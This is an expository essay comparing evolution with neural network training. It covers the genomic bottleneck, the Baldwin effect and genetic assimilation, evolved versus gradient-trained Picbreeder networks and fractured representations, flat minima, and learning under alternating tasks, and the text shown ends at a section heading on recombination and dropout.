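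A genome is large enough to list every connection in a very small nervous system. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) note in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* that the roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and a genome of up to 200 million bits, while a table of every possible connection needs only about 90,000. Larger brains have too many connections to list, so the genome must instead encode rules of development that produce them. Zador calls this constraint the genomic bottleneck. Ordinary gradient descent has no equivalent, because it stores and adjusts every weight separately. If the bottleneck produces some of the structure in brains, trained networks may well lack that structure.

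### Rules instead of connections

Growing nerve fibres can find their targets by marker molecules on the surfaces of other cells. Suppose there are ten such markers and 1,024 neurons, each with a different combination of them. A rule that connects each neuron to every neuron that differs from it in exactly one marker produces 10,240 of the roughly one million possible connections. Such a rule is an indirect encoding, which describes how to build a network without listing the network's parts.

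If a mutation changes "one" to "two", the neurons form 46,080 new connections. Each extra connection between two arbitrary neurons is harder to arrange, because the description needs 20 bits to name both neurons. Regular patterns therefore take fewer bits to describe than irregular ones. Under gradient descent, an irregular change to the weights is no harder to make than a regular one.

The same point holds for any encoding with fewer numbers than the network it builds. If development turns a genome $g$ into weights $W=D(g)$, a small mutation $\Delta g$ changes the weights by

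$$\Delta W\approx\frac{\partial D}{\partial g}\,\Delta g.$$

When a genome of 2,000 numbers encodes a network's 600,000 weights, small mutations can move the weights in at most 2,000 independent directions, while gradient descent directly on the weights can move them in all 600,000.

### Zador's argument

Zador, a neuroscientist, used the count in a wider argument about why young animals need so little experience. One image system trained on more than 10 million labelled examples, and a child asking a question every second would need about four months without sleep to collect as many. Zador argued that most animal behaviour doesn't come from learning. For example, a colt can walk within hours of birth, and deer mice dig the type of burrow typical of their own species even if foster mothers of another species raise them. Some researchers had instead concluded that brains must have a much better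 learning algorithm, one that needs no labels.

In Zador's account, evolution is an outer loop that extracts regularities over many generations, and learning is an inner loop within one lifetime. Training a network from random weights has to do the work of both loops, so he suggested that "supervised evolution" would describe it about as well as "supervised learning" does. This seems right, and it makes it misleading to compare a child's data directly with a network's.

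He also proposed, more speculatively, that the bottleneck improves the wiring rules the genome encodes. A short description has no room for accidental details, so it should favour rules that work in many situations. As evidence, he cited the similar wiring of the visual and auditory cortex. He added that the modest size of the human genome may be an advantage and not just a limit, since the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as large. The lungfish is weak evidence for this because much of the DNA in very large genomes is repetitive, so total size is a poor guide to how much wiring information a genome could hold.

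### A network that generates another network

Shuvaev and colleagues, including Zador, tested the idea on artificial networks. A small network, the g-network (for genome), generates the weights of a large one, the p-network (for phenotype). Each neuron in the p-network has a binary label, much like the markers above. The g-network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the weight of the connection between them. Running it on every pair builds the whole p-network. Pattern-producing networks, another indirect encoding, work similarly.

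The p-network for recognising handwritten digits had 636,010 adjustable numbers, and the g-networks that generated it had 1,973 in total. In each round, the p-network trained on 10,000 images, the g-networks trained to approximate the resulting weights, and their approximation became the p-network's next starting point. After 500 rounds, the generated p-network recognised 94 percent of new digits before any further training.

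| Task | Compression | Random weights | Weights from g-networks | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 10% | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 10% | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) | 92-fold | 10% | 76% | 89% |

When Shuvaev and colleagues shuffled the generated weights of the digit network, its accuracy fell to chance, so its accuracy had depended on how the weights were arranged. But the shuffled network still learned much faster than one with ordinary random weights. Part of the speedup may therefore come from having weights of suitable sizes.

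On the photographs, the compressed networks started with higher accuracy than a network with random weights, but they did not learn faster. From that higher accuracy, they followed the same learning curve as the random network.

Shuvaev and colleagues found mixed results on new tasks. Starting from the generated digit network slightly slowed learning to classify clothing. Starting from the photograph network cut the time to learn house numbers from about 20 passes through the data to one, but copying the full uncompressed weights worked equally well. Compression had a clear advantage over copying when only the early layers carried over. A network given just the generated first layer reached 50 percent accuracy after 3.2 passes, compared with 4.8 when that layer was copied directly. Carrying over only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from random weights.

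They also trained a simulated cheetah to run. Uncompressed networks often earned their reward by tumbling or by sliding on the animal's back, while the compressed ones ran normally. When they increased gravity by half, both kinds of network did badly at first, but the compressed ones recovered much sooner. This is the best evidence that a bottleneck favours solutions that generalise, but the compression was only about fivefold and the learning curves came from four training runs.

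The experiments show that alternating training can find networks that are both highly compressible and good at their task, but they don't show that a genome could specify a human brain this way. The largest compression that left performance nearly intact was about 3,500-fold, on a video game, far short of 600,000-fold. The labels of the digit network's input neurons also encoded their positions in the image, so the g-network was given a map that a developing animal has to build.

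### Selecting networks for how well they learn

In that procedure, each generation inherits a compressed copy of what the previous one learned. Such inheritance of acquired traits is called Lamarckian, and Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that it is biologically unrealistic. Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, removed this inheritance with a method they call evolutionary conditioning. They briefly train each network in a population by gradient descent, then score it. The best networks become parents, but their offspring inherit the weights from before training, with small random changes, so learning affects only which networks reproduce.

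One task was to learn facts about plants and animals, for example that a canary can grow, move, fly and sing. Over 4,000 generations, the networks' performance before training did not improve, but the number of passes through the data they needed to learn the facts fell from 1,597 to 148. Ordinary networks first learn to separate plants from animals and only later birds from fish, while the conditioned networks learned all these distinctions together. On a second task, balancing a pole, conditioned networks did no better than untrained ones, although their choices agreed with those of successful networks more often than chance.

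Midler and Pan Vazquez conclude that selection had tuned the weights for fast learning. Random drift may explain part of the result. The weights started between −0.1 and 0.1, with a standard deviation of about 0.06. Each generation added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, which over 4,000 generations accumulates to

$$0.01\times\sqrt{4000}\approx0.63$$

even without selection. Larger starting weights can speed up training by themselves, because the gradient for one layer depends on the size of the weights in the next. For example, the two-weight network that has to output $4x$ gets close to the solution about twice as fast if both weights start at 0.63 instead of 0.06. Larger weights could also disrupt the usual order of learning. A control population with the same mutations but randomly chosen parents would separate drift from selection.

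### How an acquired trait becomes inherited

The Baldwin effect, which the psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed in 1896, is a way for learning to guide evolution even though nothing an individual learns enters its genes. It starts with selection for learning ability. If individuals that learn a useful behaviour quickly leave more offspring, genes that supply part of the behaviour from birth will spread, because they leave less to learn. Eventually the behaviour may become innate.

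The biologist Conrad Waddington demonstrated a similar shift from an acquired trait to an inherited one, with heat in place of learning. In *Genetic Assimilation of an Acquired Character* (1953), he reports keeping fruit fly pupae at 40 °C for four hours. About a third developed wings with a broken or missing crossvein, a defect that never appeared in untreated flies of the same stock. He bred only from the flies that responded and repeated the treatment every generation. By generation 18, over 96 percent responded. From generation 14, a few flies developed the defect without heat. By breeding from such flies, he produced lines in which 67 to 95 percent had the defect at normal temperature. He called the process genetic assimilation.

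A threshold model explains how this can happen without any effect of heat on the genes. Suppose many genes and chance together determine each fly's tendency towards the defect, and this tendency follows a bell curve across the stock. The vein breaks when the tendency passes a threshold, and heat raises every fly's tendency by 3.2 standard deviations. In the original stock, 34 percent of heated flies pass the threshold, but only about 1 in 7,000 unheated ones do. Selection among heated flies raises the average tendency. Once 85 percent of heated flies develop the defect, the model predicts it in about 1.5 percent of unheated flies. In generation 16, Waddington found the defect in 85 percent of heated flies and 1 to 2 percent of unheated ones. The figure of 3.2 comes from fitting these data, so the agreement illustrates the model without testing it.

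Heat was useful because it exposed genetic differences that normal development hides. Waddington's crosses confirmed that many genes contributed, and he argued that the variants were already present in the original stock. Sabarís, Schuettengruber and colleagues (2025), in *A mechanistic basis for genetic assimilation in natural fly populations*, tested this with another heat-induced defect, extra wing veins. A genetically mixed population assimilated the trait by selection on existing variants. One inbred line that had kept an unusual amount of variation also assimilated it, but a line with about a quarter as much variation never did. The researchers found no sign that mutations caused by heat had driven the change. Genes to Genomes, a genetics blog, describes a different repeat in which new mutations could also produce assimilation.

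Sabarís and colleagues also selected for extra veins without heat, and the trait still evolved. Heat was therefore unnecessary in populations where some untreated flies already showed the trait. In the mixed population, selection with and without heat favoured partly different gene variants. The trait had more than one genetic basis, and the conditions during selection influenced which one evolved.

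### Hinton and Nowlan's simulation

*How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) is the best-known demonstration of the Baldwin effect. Hinton and Nowlan simulated organisms with 20 possible neural connections, each controlled by one gene. Each gene has three possible forms, or alleles: right, wrong and learnable. A learnable allele lets the organism switch the connection on or off during its life. The organism benefits only if all 20 connections are right.

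There were 1,000 organisms. At the start, a quarter of the alleles were right, a quarter wrong and half learnable. Each organism tried random settings of its switches up to 1,000 times and stopped if it found the answer. An organism that succeeded on trial $g$ had fitness

$$w=1+19\left(1-\frac{g}{1000}\right),$$

compared with 1 for failure and 20 for an organism born with all 20 connections right. Parents were chosen in proportion to fitness. Their offspring received a mixture of both parents' alleles, but none of the switch settings. (Midler and Pan Vazquez wrongly list the simulation among those that pass on learned weights.)

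A single wrong allele makes success impossible. The chance of having none is $0.75^{20}$, or about 3 in 1,000, so a starting population contains about three organisms that could ever succeed. An organism with ten learnable alleles and no wrong ones has 1,024 possible settings and about a 62 percent chance of finding the right one within 1,000 trials. But most of the three have more than ten learnable alleles, because an allele that isn't wrong is twice as likely to be learnable as right. Across all possible starting populations, the chance that at least one organism succeeds in the first generation is about 43 percent. Without learning, the chance that a starting population contains an organism with 20 right alleles is about one in a billion.

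Learning turns an isolated peak of fitness into a slope. For organisms with no wrong alleles, the formula gives:

| Learnable alleles | Chance of success | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 11% | 2.1 |
| 10 | 62% | 7.9 |
| 5 | nearly 100% | 19.4 |
| 2 | nearly 100% | 19.9 |
| 0 | born with the answer | 20 |

Houghton (2024) writes in *Cooperation as well as learning* that learning gives value to part of a set of genes that would otherwise be useless until complete. In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, the wrong alleles disappeared within a few dozen generations, and the population solved the problem with far fewer organisms than the million or so possible networks. They never saw it solve the problem without learning. *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks* points out that this "learning" was only random guessing, but Hinton and Nowlan argued that a better learning method would strengthen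 the effect.

### Whether learning speeds up evolution

The table also shows why assimilation tends to stop before all the learnable alleles are replaced. An organism with five learnable alleles is already within about 3 percent of the maximum, and replacing the last one adds only 0.2 percent, which is barely enough for selection to overcome drift in a population of 1,000. Learnable alleles remained common in the original simulation, so Fontanari and Santos (2017) objected in *The revival of the Baldwin effect* that it had shown only that selection favours the ability to learn, whereas the Baldwin effect requires the learned behaviour to become innate.

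They ran the simulation until every organism was genetically identical. All 20 right alleles took over in 16.7 percent of runs with learning, and by their estimate in about 1 in 10 million without it. Successful runs took about 2,000 generations on average. In the other runs, another allele took over at one or more positions, and the model has no mutation to bring the right one back. The right genotype took over most often with about 250 trials per lifetime, and less often with more, because easier learning makes the top of the slope flatter. Morgan (2020) describes the same trade-off in other theoretical work, in which flexibility helps a useful trait appear sooner but delays its genetic fixation.

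*Phenotypic plasticity, the Baldwin effect, and the speeding up of evolution* (Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari, 2015) contains a more basic objection. Hinton and Nowlan had claimed that without learning, even a perfect genotype would soon vanish because mating would break it up. Santos and colleagues showed that it would spread. An offspring of a perfect parent and a random one has about a 1/19 chance of being perfect, but a perfect parent gets 20 times as many matings as an ordinary one. It therefore leaves 20/19 perfect offspring on average, just above the one needed to replace it, even counting only matings in which it is the first parent. In 14 of 100 simulated populations without learning, the right genotype took over within 150 generations.

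Those populations started with half their alleles right, compared with a quarter in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, so a random organism has all 20 right with probability $2^{-20}$ rather than $2^{-40}$. The dispute therefore depends on what should replace the learnable alleles in a fair comparison. If they count as useless without learning, learning makes success about a million times more likely. If half become right and half wrong, learning makes hardly any difference. In longer runs of this kind, Santos and colleagues found that the right genotype took over the population in 17.2 percent of runs without learning and 16.7 percent with it, and that this took about 170 generations without learning and 2,000 with it. These figures leave out another benefit of learning, which is that organisms that learn get most of the reward within a few dozen generations, long before the behaviour becomes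 innate, if it ever does.

The shape of the fitness landscape also matters. Ancel (2000), in *Undermining the Baldwin expediting effect*, observed that models in which flexibility speeds up evolution give one phenotype high fitness and all others the same lower fitness. Hinton and Nowlan had already said that the effect is of little interest if evolution has a gradual path to follow. A more recent reply, *Facilitation of evolution by plasticity scales with phenotypic complexity*, argues that flexibility can help integrated, complex traits appear quickly. Direct evidence of the Baldwin effect is scarce. Santos and colleagues knew of no clear natural case, and Waddington's fly experiments involved existing genetic variation that responded to heat, not learned behaviour. The simulations show that learned behaviour can become innate, but they do not show that this happens often.

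The lack of gradual paths matters less for trained networks, because engineers normally choose losses that give gradient descent the slope it needs from the start.

### Equivalents in training

Meta-learning is the closest counterpart to selection for learning ability. In one common form, an outer loop looks for starting weights from which a network can learn any of several tasks quickly. If each task allows one gradient step, the outer loop minimises

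$$\sum_i L_i\big(w-\eta\nabla L_i(w)\big),$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on task $i$. As in evolutionary conditioning, performance after learning determines which starting weights are good. But the outer loop can calculate how each starting weight affects the later loss, whereas evolution receives only a score.

A small example shows what such starting weights contain. A network has one weight $w$ and two tasks, with losses $\tfrac12w^2$ and $5(w-1)^2$. Ordinary training on both tasks together gives $w=0.91$, close to the second task's target of 1. Now suppose the network instead takes one gradient step, with learning rate 0.1, on whichever task it is given. That step solves the second task exactly from any starting point, but leaves most of the error on the first. The best starting weight is therefore 0, the first task's target, and the second task has no influence on it despite having the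 steeper loss.

In the same way, selection in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation has almost no effect on the last few connections, because organisms learn them easily. Inheritance stores what is slow to learn, as long as having to learn the rest barely reduces fitness. If mistakes early in life are deadly, selection also favours innate knowledge of things that are easy to learn.

Genetic assimilation has a looser counterpart in what engineers often call context distillation. Engineers record a language model's outputs when its prompt contains certain instructions, then train the model to give the same outputs without the instructions. As with the flies, a response that first needed an outside trigger later appears without one.

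Distillation, however, takes the behaviour that the instructions trigger as a target and calculates how to change each weight to reproduce it. In Waddington's experiment, nothing transferred the effect of heat to the genes. Selection made existing variants more common, and these could produce the defect by a different route from the heat. To imitate assimilation, engineers would have to make random variants of the model, keep those that respond best to the instructions, and continue until the behaviour appeared without the instructions.

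Hinton and Nowlan also explained why animals could hardly write what they learn into their genes. To find the right genetic change, an organism would have to work backwards from the learned trait through learning and development, which are complicated and partly random. Ordinary training avoids this problem because it directly changes the weights that the next copy of the model receives. Shuvaev and colleagues had to solve it approximately, by training the g-network to imitate the learned weights.

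If Hinton and Nowlan's organisms could write their switch settings into their genes, the first successful learner could pass on all 20 right connections at once. Genetic assimilation takes thousands of generations and usually leaves some connections to learning. Writing settings directly into the genes would also preserve learned details that are useless or specific to one situation, which assimilation would not favour. An animal's genome should therefore contain only the part of its ancestors' learning that selection favoured, whereas a trained network's weights contain everything that training put there.

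### Structure that depends on the bottleneck

The clearest prediction of the genomic bottleneck is repeated structure. Neuroscientists have long suspected that the cortex consists of many copies of one basic circuit, which a short genome can encode once and reuse. An ordinary fully connected network is under no such pressure to repeat its weights. The task doesn't require repetition either, since the uncompressed digit network reached 98 percent without the bottleneck. Convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, do apply the same small filter across an image, but only because their designers force those weights to be equal, so the architecture imposes the repetition that a short genome would.

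A second prediction is that a few properties of two neurons should be enough to estimate the connection between them. Shuvaev and colleagues found that the weights of their compressed digit network varied along fewer dimensions than those of an ordinary network. Engineers can often delete 90 percent of a trained network's weights with little loss, but this isn't evidence for the prediction, because the remaining connections may follow no rule. Shuvaev and colleagues estimate that a list of only the connections that exist in the cortex would still fill about 260 terabytes.

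Both predictions depend on how a system encodes its structure, not on which search process improves it. Shuvaev and colleagues used gradient descent with a bottleneck. Evolution strategies and evolutionary conditioning mutate the weights directly, without a bottleneck, so they give no more reason to expect repeated circuits than ordinary training does. To measure the difference a bottleneck makes, researchers could fit a small generator to an ordinary trained network, with freedom to choose the neurons' labels, and find how far it can compress the weights before performance collapses. If ordinary networks compressed as well as those trained through a bottleneck, wiring rules found in brains would be a better guide to trained networks than the count of bits suggests.

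## The same picture from an evolved and a trained network: evolvability and canalization

An evolved network and a trained one may differ internally just because they do different tasks. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing a small evolved network that draws a skull with another network trained by gradient descent to draw the same image. The two skulls look identical, but the hidden neurons that produce them work very differently.

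### Two networks for one skull

The evolved network comes from Picbreeder, a website that ran from 2008 to about 2016 and let people breed images with no set target. A user saw 15 images, chose one or more as parents, and got a new set of mutated offspring. Users could publish images they liked, and others could continue breeding from them.

Each image comes from its own network. The network's inputs are the position of one pixel ($x$ and $y$), the pixel's distance from the centre, and a constant. Its outputs are the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network at every position draws the picture, so the picture shows the network's output for every input in the frame.

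The neurons apply a mixture of functions, including sines, sigmoids and bell curves, which make some regularities easy to produce. For example, a neuron that computes

$$g(x)=2e^{-x^2}-1$$

has the same value at $x$ and $-x$. If all later neurons receive $x$ only through $g$, the picture is symmetric whatever the later weights are, and a mutation in one of those weights changes both sides alike.

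Picbreeder used an algorithm called NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), which starts with very small networks. Mutations can add neurons and connections as well as change weights. The resulting wiring is irregular, with connections that skip several layers. Gradient descent failed to learn the skull with this wiring in all three attempts.

Kumar and colleagues therefore converted the evolved network into a standard layered one. They sorted the neurons into layers so that each neuron came after the ones it depends on. Where a connection skipped layers, they added neurons that pass the value along unchanged. The converted network does the same calculation as the original. They then gave the same architecture random weights and trained it for 100,000 steps on all 65,536 pixels. This architecture can represent the evolved solution, but training found a different one.

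### Neuron images and weight sweeps

A hidden neuron also has one value for each pixel, so its activity forms an image. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists through the later ones. Separate neurons correspond to the outline of the skull, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. This network has only 24 distinct neuron images because many neurons just carry values forward. In the trained network, the two sides become symmetric only at the output layer, and many neurons show fine, irregular patterns that don't resemble a skull.

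Kumar and colleagues then varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, changing one weight opened the mouth and changing another made an eye wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the skull and nearly always broke its symmetry. They found the same contrast with a butterfly and an apple. Changing a single weight in the evolved apple network swung the stem around the top of the fruit.

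"Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning: The Fractured Entangled Representation Hypothesis" calls the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate pieces of computation handle a single regularity, such as the skull's left-right symmetry. It is entangled because changing one feature disturbs others that ought to be independent. The opposite is a unified factored representation, in which each regularity appears once and independent features have separate controls. The trained network draws the skull without such a representation, so the task does not require one.

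The trained network might still be orderly along axes that combine several neurons. To check this, Kumar and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of neurons that vary most. The resulting images were slightly more orderly than before but still much less orderly than the evolved network's. The researchers also moved groups of weights in random directions, a test that doesn't depend on the choice of perpendicular axes. The evolved picture changed in meaningful ways and stayed symmetric, while the trained one became distorted. The mixture of activation functions didn't cause the disorder either. Networks built only from ReLU units, which turn negative inputs into zero and pass positive ones unchanged, also had neurons that showed skull shapes overlaid with fine patterns, which cancelled out by the output.

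Kumar and colleagues made these judgements mostly by eye, on three images. They published all the weight sweeps so that others can check their selection, but they gave no numerical score for fracture.

*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) restates the idea in causal terms: two representations can match on all observed data and still respond differently when someone intervenes. The training data for the skull covered the whole picture, so the networks' outputs differ only when their weights change, as they do in every generation of an evolving population.

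### Selection for good mutants

A parent's long-run success depends on how well its mutated offspring do. Suppose a genotype with fitness $w$ has $w$ offspring, a fraction $q$ of them escape harmful mutations, and the rest leave no descendants. Its lineage grows by a factor of $wq$ per generation. A genotype with fitness 2 and half its offspring unharmed only maintains its numbers, because $2\times0.5=1$. One with fitness 1.5 and 90 percent of its offspring unharmed grows by a factor of $1.5\times0.9=1.35$. If the two start in equal numbers, the less fit genotype is about 20 times as common after ten generations.

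The winner depends on the mutation rate. If harmful mutations occur independently, halving the rate replaces $q$ with $\sqrt q$:

| Mutation rate | Growth of the fitter, fragile genotype | Growth of the less fit, robust genotype |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 1.35 |
| Half | 1.41 | 1.42 |
| A quarter | 1.68 | 1.46 |

In 2001 Claus Wilke and colleagues demonstrated this reversal in digital organisms, small computer programs that copy themselves with errors and compete. Forty ancestors each founded two populations, one with a mutation rate four times as high as the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the dominant genotype from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. When these 12 pairs competed at a range of mutation rates, the slower genotype won in every pair once the rate was high enough. The team called this "survival of the flattest" because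 the slower genotypes occupied lower but flatter fitness peaks.

Robustness to mutation is a form of canalization, in which development keeps the phenotype nearly unchanged despite mutations or disturbances. Mark Siegal and Aviv Bergman showed in 2002 that canalization can evolve without long selection for one best phenotype, which had been a common explanation for it. They simulated networks of genes that regulate one another, and let individuals survive with any stable pattern of gene activity. The networks still became less sensitive to mutation, especially those with many connections, probably because mutants whose gene activity never settled died, which favoured parents that produced few of them. Canalization can therefore be process-favoured structure even when selection favours no particular phenotype.

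A weight that opens the skull's mouth requires not only robustness but also evolvability, the capacity to produce useful variants when changed at random. In 1996 Günter Wagner and Lee Altenberg argued that evolvability depends on how genotypes map to phenotypes, and that this map can itself evolve. Picbreeder made it unusually easy for the map to evolve, because users could continue breeding from an image only if some of the 15 variants they saw were interesting. This selection resembles evolution under changing goals, except that nobody chose the goals in advance.

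In 2018, Joost Huizinga, Kenneth Stanley and Jeff Clune found both evolvability and canalization in Picbreeder's networks. The networks resisted harmful mutations, and they commonly had separate controls for features that a person might want to vary, such as the size of an apple and the angle of its stem.

### Flat minima

Gradient descent has no offspring, but it also tends to avoid steep valleys in the loss landscape. At a distance $w$ from a minimum with curvature $h$, the loss is about $\tfrac12hw^2$. Each step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $w$ by $1-\eta h$, so the weights move away from the minimum if $\eta h$ exceeds 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent cannot settle where the curvature is above 20. In SGD, minibatch noise can also push the weights out of narrow valleys.

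Mutation has a similar effect. If it adds noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to every weight, the average loss of the mutants is

$$\mathbb{E}[L(w+\varepsilon)]\approx L(w)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_i h_i,$$

where $h_i$ is the curvature along weight $i$. At equal loss, selection among lineages therefore favours the flatter minimum.

The similarity does not extend to which changes count as good. The skull network's loss measures only the difference from the target image, so an open mouth raises it just as a meaningless smear does. Changing the weight that opens the mouth may well raise the loss steeply. A preference for flat minima can favour networks whose output changes little when their weights change, but not networks whose output changes in useful ways.

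Flatness also depends on how one measures a change to the weights. In the two-weight network that has to output $4x$, the total curvature at a perfect solution is $w_1^2+w_2^2$, which is 8 for the weights 2 and 2 but 17 for 1 and 4. But if mutations change each weight by a random percentage, the two solutions are equally robust. So the flattest solution for gradient descent may not be the flattest for evolution.

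SGD's noise comes from the gradient, so it fades as a model approaches a perfect fit, whereas mutation never stops. Kumar and colleagues used every pixel at every step, so their training had no minibatch noise. Training on small batches might have produced a somewhat different skull.

Flat minima may even make fracture more likely. Kucharavy and colleagues proposed that flatness comes from redundancy, with a network having several ways to recognise the same thing. They trained networks on eight of the ten handwritten digits, using settings that lead to flatter or sharper minima. The networks in flatter minima coped better with noise in the images, but they didn't generalise better. Nor did they learn the two missing digits any faster, apart from a head start from performing better on the other eight. The settings differed in more than flatness, so other causes are possible. Still, if redundancy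 makes minima flat, SGD's bias towards flat minima leads away from networks like the evolved skull, in which each regularity appears only once.

### Neutral sets under alternating tasks

In biology, a genotype in a large neutral set also tends to be robust, meaning that many of its mutants have the same phenotype. In 2025 García-Galindo and Ahnert studied an evolutionary model in which two environments alternate. They found that how well one genotype performs in both depends on neutral set size, how much the environments' requirements differ, the time between switches, and the mutation rate.

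Skriloff (2026), in *Dimensionless Controls of Plasticity Under Alternating Tasks*, tested whether the same factors matter under SGD. Each network had to label all 128 strings of seven bits, and the correct labels alternated between two sets. Skriloff estimated the size of a neutral set from the chance that random weights give the right labels. There were 27 pairs of label sets, six learning rates and six switching periods, with ten runs of each combination, or 9,720 runs in all. The table gives the share of the variation in each outcome (on a logarithmic scale) that each factor explained:

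| Factor | Forgetting after a switch | Distance from mastering both tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Share of labels that differ | 50% | 94% |
| Learning rate | 22% | 0.2% |
| Switching period | 13% | 0.3% |
| Neutral set size | 0.03% | 0.01% |

The 94 percent reflects a limit that applies to any process. As with the retina goals, a network without a cue can't satisfy both sets of labels. Where the two sets disagree, a network that gives one label probability $p$ gives the other $1-p$, and the product $p(1-p)$ is at most ¼. Skriloff scored performance on each task as $e^{-\text{loss}}$, which is 1 when performance is perfect. If a share $r$ of the labels differ, the distance from a perfect score on both tasks is at least

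$$\sqrt2\,(1-2^{-r}),$$

or about 0.41 when half the labels differ. This limit leaves little variation for neutral set size to explain. Forgetting has no such minimum, however, and neutral set size hardly affected it either.

Skriloff suggests that an evolving population spreads across its neutral set, while a single SGD run occupies only one point in it. If so, neutral set size should matter more when many networks train together or when training includes a lot of added noise. The tasks were also tiny compared with those of modern networks. But for now, biological results that depend on the size of neutral sets are poor evidence about a single trained network.

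### Alternative explanations for the orderly skull

Selection for good mutants is only one possible reason for the difference between the two skulls. People also tend to like symmetry, and they chose it long before anything looked like a skull. It appeared in the skull's ancestry between iterations 20 and 36, and the later images inherited it. Gradient descent moved directly towards the finished image without a symmetric stage. The evolved network also grew from a small one, while the trained network was full size from the start.

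The choice of target also makes the comparison uneven. The skull is an image that a compact evolved network happened to produce, and a network trained by gradient descent then had to copy it. Picbreeder's users were never asked to copy an image that gradient descent had produced.

A 2011 experiment by Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley separates some of these causes. They ran NEAT with Picbreeder images as fixed targets and no human choices. The resulting networks had many more neurons and connections than the originals, which Kumar and colleagues read as a hint of fracture. If that reading is right, random mutation, selection and wiring that grows aren't enough to produce an orderly network. Lineage selection presumably acted in these runs too, but with a fixed target it favors robustness and gives no advantage to mutants that differ in interesting ways.

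In *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) replaced Picbreeder's users with vision-language models. The models chose parents from 15 images at a time, published one image after 20 generations, and could continue from each other's work. One network they bred drew a rougher skull. When the researchers varied its weights, the picture changed fairly smoothly and mostly remained a skull, unlike the picture from the gradient-trained network. But they found no weights that cleanly controlled the mouth or an eye.

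This intermediate result suggests that much of the order can arise without human users, although the models had learned from human data and may share human tastes. The search was also partly goal-directed, because the models were instructed to evolve images of familiar objects. Earle and colleagues displayed the weights that changed the most pixels, whereas Kumar and colleagues chose sweeps that were representative but showed each network at its best, so the two sets of pictures are not strictly comparable. Earle and colleagues also note that their skull differs from the original and that NEAT differs from gradient descent on fixed wiring.

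| Search | Target | Wiring | Resulting network |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on Picbreeder | None | Grows | Symmetry appears once, with separate controls for features |
| Vision-language models | Familiar objects in general | Grows | Smooth changes, no separate controls |
| NEAT without people | One image | Grows | Larger than the original |
| Gradient descent | One image | Fixed | Fractured and entangled |

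The table fits the view that a fixed target matters more than the choice between mutation and gradients. Kumar and colleagues also lean toward this view. They expect fracture in evolutionary algorithms that pursue a single fixed objective, and they do not claim that all training by SGD must produce it. The evidence is still limited, because it includes only one skull from the vision-language models and no gradient-trained network that lacked a fixed target.

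### Orderly networks from gradient descent

Gradient descent can produce more orderly networks if the loss rewards order. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained the layered butterfly network together with a second network that compressed each neuron's image to two numbers and rebuilt the image from them. They added the rebuilding error to the butterfly network's loss, so training favoured neurons with regular patterns. The second network learned only from the parts it already rebuilt best, so that it would not adapt to irregular patterns.

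The butterfly network's neurons became visibly more symmetric, although the results varied with the random starting weights and the butterfly's body was slightly less accurate. Many neurons showed nearly the same pattern, so the network was more regular but still redundant. Even so, fracture does not seem to be inherent in gradient descent.

Whether a network's representation is fractured affects its later learning. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained evolved and gradient-trained networks further on one part of a picture. They changed that part in small steps towards a variation, such as an open mouth, and back, for 30 cycles, then measured the damage to the rest of the picture. The evolved networks forgot less in all four tasks of this kind, even though the gradient-trained networks used the best settings found in a search.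 When the new target was an X painted over one side of the skull, both kinds of network forgot a great deal.

The variations in the four tasks came from changing single weights in the evolved networks, which might have given those networks an advantage, so Lehman and Stanley repeated the test with variations from an image-editing model. The evolved skull still forgot less, though not every target they tried worked equally well. Adding spare neurons to the evolved networks increased forgetting. When gradient descent first trained fresh networks to imitate the evolved networks' internal representations, they forgot less than ordinary networks.

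Forgetting is better evidence of entanglement than of fracture, however. Consider a network that computes $|x|$ as

$$a\max(0,x)+b\max(0,-x).$$

The network is fractured because it has separate weights for positive and negative $x$. Yet training on positive $x$ never changes $b$, the weight for negative $x$, so the network forgets nothing about negative $x$. A low score for forgetting therefore doesn't prove that a network represents a regularity only once.

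These follow-ups all share authors with the 2025 paper, and none examines a large language model. Kumar and colleagues' evidence about such models is mostly indirect. For example, GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials but failed every time with chickens, ducks and geese. They take this as a sign that the model had separate procedures for the same sum. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake, but this doesn't show whether it had a single procedure for addition or better coverage of separate cases. They also cite studies of the internal workings of language models, which found arithmetic built from many narrow rules, each valid for a limited range of numbers.

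Unlike the skull network, large models are trained on many examples of each regularity. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a network trained on a great many skulls might come to represent symmetry once, though it might instead accumulate more fragments. Sheppard and colleagues' second experiment offers some support for the first possibility. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on half of all division problems modulo 97. With ordinary weight decay, it fitted the training problems within about 1,000 steps but typically took 98,000 to solve the rest, a delay that researchers call grokking. During that delay, its irregular internal patterns gradually became highly regular. Their regularity penalty shortened the wait to as little as 8,000 steps, but gradient descent reached an orderly solution without it.

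## Sexual recombination, mixability and dropout

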